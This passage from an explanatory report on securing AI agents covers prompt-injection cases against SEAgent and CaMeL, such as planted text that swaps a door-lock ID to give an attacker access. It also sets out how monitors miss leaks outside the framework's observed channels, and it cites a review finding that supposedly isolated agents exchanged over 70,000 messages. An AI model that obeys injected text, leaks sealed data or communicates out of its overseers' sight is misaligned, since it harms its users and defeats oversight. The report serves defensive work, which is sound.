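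The office also can't add the exception "unless the employee asked", because the rule language has terms for agents, tools and databases but not for the user's request. Since rules can test a tool's inputs, the office could instead add an exception for emails to the client's address. SEAgent would then allow the comparison to be sent and still block the planted request to forward the price list elsewhere.

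In another case, Ji and colleagues attack CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message that substitutes another ID, and the agent gives the attacker access without departing from its plan. A rule against any path from messages to the lock would prevent this but would also keep the daughter out. Asking the homeowner to confirm would work better, provided the question displayed the ID.

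### Channels outside the graph

Zhou and Zhang point out that checks on an agent's history can enforce a rule only if the monitor observes the relevant events. SEAgent observes messages and tool calls that go through the agent framework. If two tools exchange data through a service that the framework doesn't control, the graph contains no arrow between them, so a path rule can't match the exchange.

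SEAgent can also miss a leak on a channel it does observe. In the EAIR experiment, the assistant revealed the sealed bid in an ordinary reply to the employee. Since no tool call followed, SEAgent would have had nothing to block.

Agents may also communicate where their developers expected no channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Zhou and Zhang describe other systems that confine an agent's processes or intercept its web requests, which can cover some of the paths that checks inside a framework miss.
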